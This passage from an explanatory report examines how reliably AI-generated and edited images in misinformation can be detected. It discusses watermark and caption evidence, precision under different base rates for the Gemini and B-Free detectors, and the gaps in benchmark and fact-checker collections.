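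Watermarks and captions are both legitimate evidence, and a fact checker would use them too, but a forger can crop out a visible watermark as easily as the researchers did. Relying on captions can also produce false positives. A model that calls a picture fake because its caption sounds false would also flag the genuine umbrella photograph if someone posted it under the wrong year. Yu and colleagues couldn't compare false-positive rates with and without the surrounding post, because none of the 638 genuine photographs had a separate cropped version.

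Invisible watermarks are harder to remove by accident or with a simple crop. Fact checkers used SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, to establish that several pictures in WildAIGC-Bench came from AI, including a supposed aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica. Google has announced partnerships with Nvidia and OpenAI to put watermarks in more tools (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary et al., 2026, *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*).

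Such a watermark is good evidence that a particular company's software processed a picture, but it doesn't show what changed. In one WildAIGC-Bench example, a picture of someone arriving at a hospital, the post disclosed AI enhancement and investigators also found a watermark. The watermark alone wouldn't have shown whether the software had sharpened the scene or invented it. The absence of a watermark proves little, since a forger can use an editor that doesn't add one.

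### How many flagged images would be fake?

AI images make up 48% of WildAIGC-Bench. Gemini flagged 370 pictures, of which 360 were AI images, so its precision, the share of flagged images that are fake, was 97%. Precision would be much lower where fakes are rare. If p is the share of fakes among all images, R the share of fakes caught and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = p·R / (p·R + (1 − p)·F).

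Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are fake. Gemini, which catches 60% of fakes and wrongly flags 1.57% of authentic images, would catch 60 fakes and flag about 155 authentic images. Of the 215 flagged images, 60 would be fake, a precision of about 28%. B-Free, which catches 36.33% of fakes and wrongly flags 3.13% of authentic images, would catch about 36 fakes and flag about 310 authentic images, a precision of about 10%.

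The 1% prevalence is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. If a fact-checking team examines only suspicious images and 10% of them are fake, precision rises to 81% for Gemini and 56% for B-Free. Gemini's false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only ten errors in 638 photographs. The standard 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.85% to 2.9%, which gives a precision between 17% and 42% at 1% prevalence. The true uncertainty is larger because many photographs came from the same galleries.

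Combining detectors can raise balanced accuracy but lower precision. If a newsroom flagged every image that either Gemini or B-Free labeled fake, it would catch 73% of the AI images. The false-positive rate would be between 3.1% and 4.7%, depending on how much the two detectors' false alarms overlap. Balanced accuracy would rise from 79% to 84–85%, but precision at 1% prevalence would fall from 28% to 14–19%.

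These figures use the detection rate for all AI images. If misleading edits are harder to detect than other AI images, as the 20 pairs suggest, precision for edits would be even lower.

### How common are edited photographs?

The available counts include only images that someone has already disputed, so they can't be used to estimate the share of fakes in the formula above. They can indicate how common edited images are relative to genuine photographs with false captions.

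Borenstein and colleagues compared their model's labels with human labels from the survey by Dufour and colleagues, using 3,629 fact-checked images from March 2022 to October 2023. The human raters had labelled 1,723 as images in a false context, nearly three times the 590 they labelled as manipulated. There were 278 labels for altered text and only 21 for AI, though most of these images predate the wide use of AI image tools.

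In the more recent posts with Community Notes, altered text was the most common kind of photo manipulation. AI-generated images and forged documents were each more common than any of the remaining kinds, including the addition, removal and replacement of objects, which are the usual edits in laboratory datasets. The count for additions is especially uncertain because human experts judged only 60% of a small sample of those labels correct.

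False context was still common in 2026. ImageWhisperer's *Bi-weekly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026), from January, lists 243 claims with old or out-of-context media, 77 with AI-generated images and 52 with manipulated images. These numbers are only a rough guide, because software sorted the claims and the 243 may include videos. In October, EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) listed the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe. It described the content behind three as misleading, one as AI-generated and one as either misleading or AI-generated.

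Misinformation also often looks different from the examples in AutoSplice or TIIL, which pair a news photograph with a separate caption. Dufour and colleagues found text in about 80% of the images they studied. In most images with a false context, the false claim was written on the picture itself. Screenshots and collages were more common than plain photographs. Some images were photographs of a screen, and photographing a screen can destroy the traces that forensic tools use. Videos became more common from 2022, and by the end of the survey in November 2023, more than 60% of the fact-checked claims with media involved video.

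### What each kind of collection leaves out

Benchmark edits tend to change objects that software can outline and replace, and researchers discard many failed edits. A forger who needs only one convincing picture can try again with a different editor, finish the edit by hand or edit something that no dataset includes.

Documented cases overrepresent fakes that are easier to prove. Fact checkers usually need solid evidence, such as the original image, an admission or a watermark, and this is easier to find when a picture shows a famous person or spreads widely. Even then, the evidence is often incomplete. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues examined 112 articles about possible AI content by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. Only 33 stated unequivocally that AI was involved, and another 13 called it almost certain. Yu and colleagues excluded uncertain cases, which makes their labels more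 reliable but probably removes some of the most convincing fakes.

The collection also draws heavily on a few organisations. Lead Stories supplied 131 of the 600 AI images, and the five largest sources together supplied 46%. When Yu and colleagues gave each source page equal weight, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 79.2% to 76.6% and B-Free's from 66.6% to 65.1%.

Fact checkers' attention also changes. Dufour and colleagues counted the fact checks each image received and found a sharp peak for AI images in early 2023, around the time of the fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket. The number then fell back to about the level for conventional edits. EDMO's *Monthly Report no. 1* (2026) attributes much of June's rise in AI content to a trend for AI-made World Cup fan clips. Such changes in the counts don't necessarily mean that deceptive editing has become more or less common.

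A documented fake may do little harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 66 of the 112 cases had little or no potential to cause specific harm, in 24 cases because too few people believed the claim. T-IMPACT's severity score does not account for whether people believe the claim. Collections may also be missing the most serious fakes. Dufour and colleagues expect platforms to remove harmful material sooner than trivial material, often before a researcher can download it.

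Edits of private photographs are probably scarce in both laboratory datasets and fact checkers' collections. The datasets mostly start from public photographs, and fact checkers often rely on finding a published original. Someone who edits a picture from their own phone may have the only authentic copy. The storefront photograph shows that such edits occur, but it became a test case only because the original became available.
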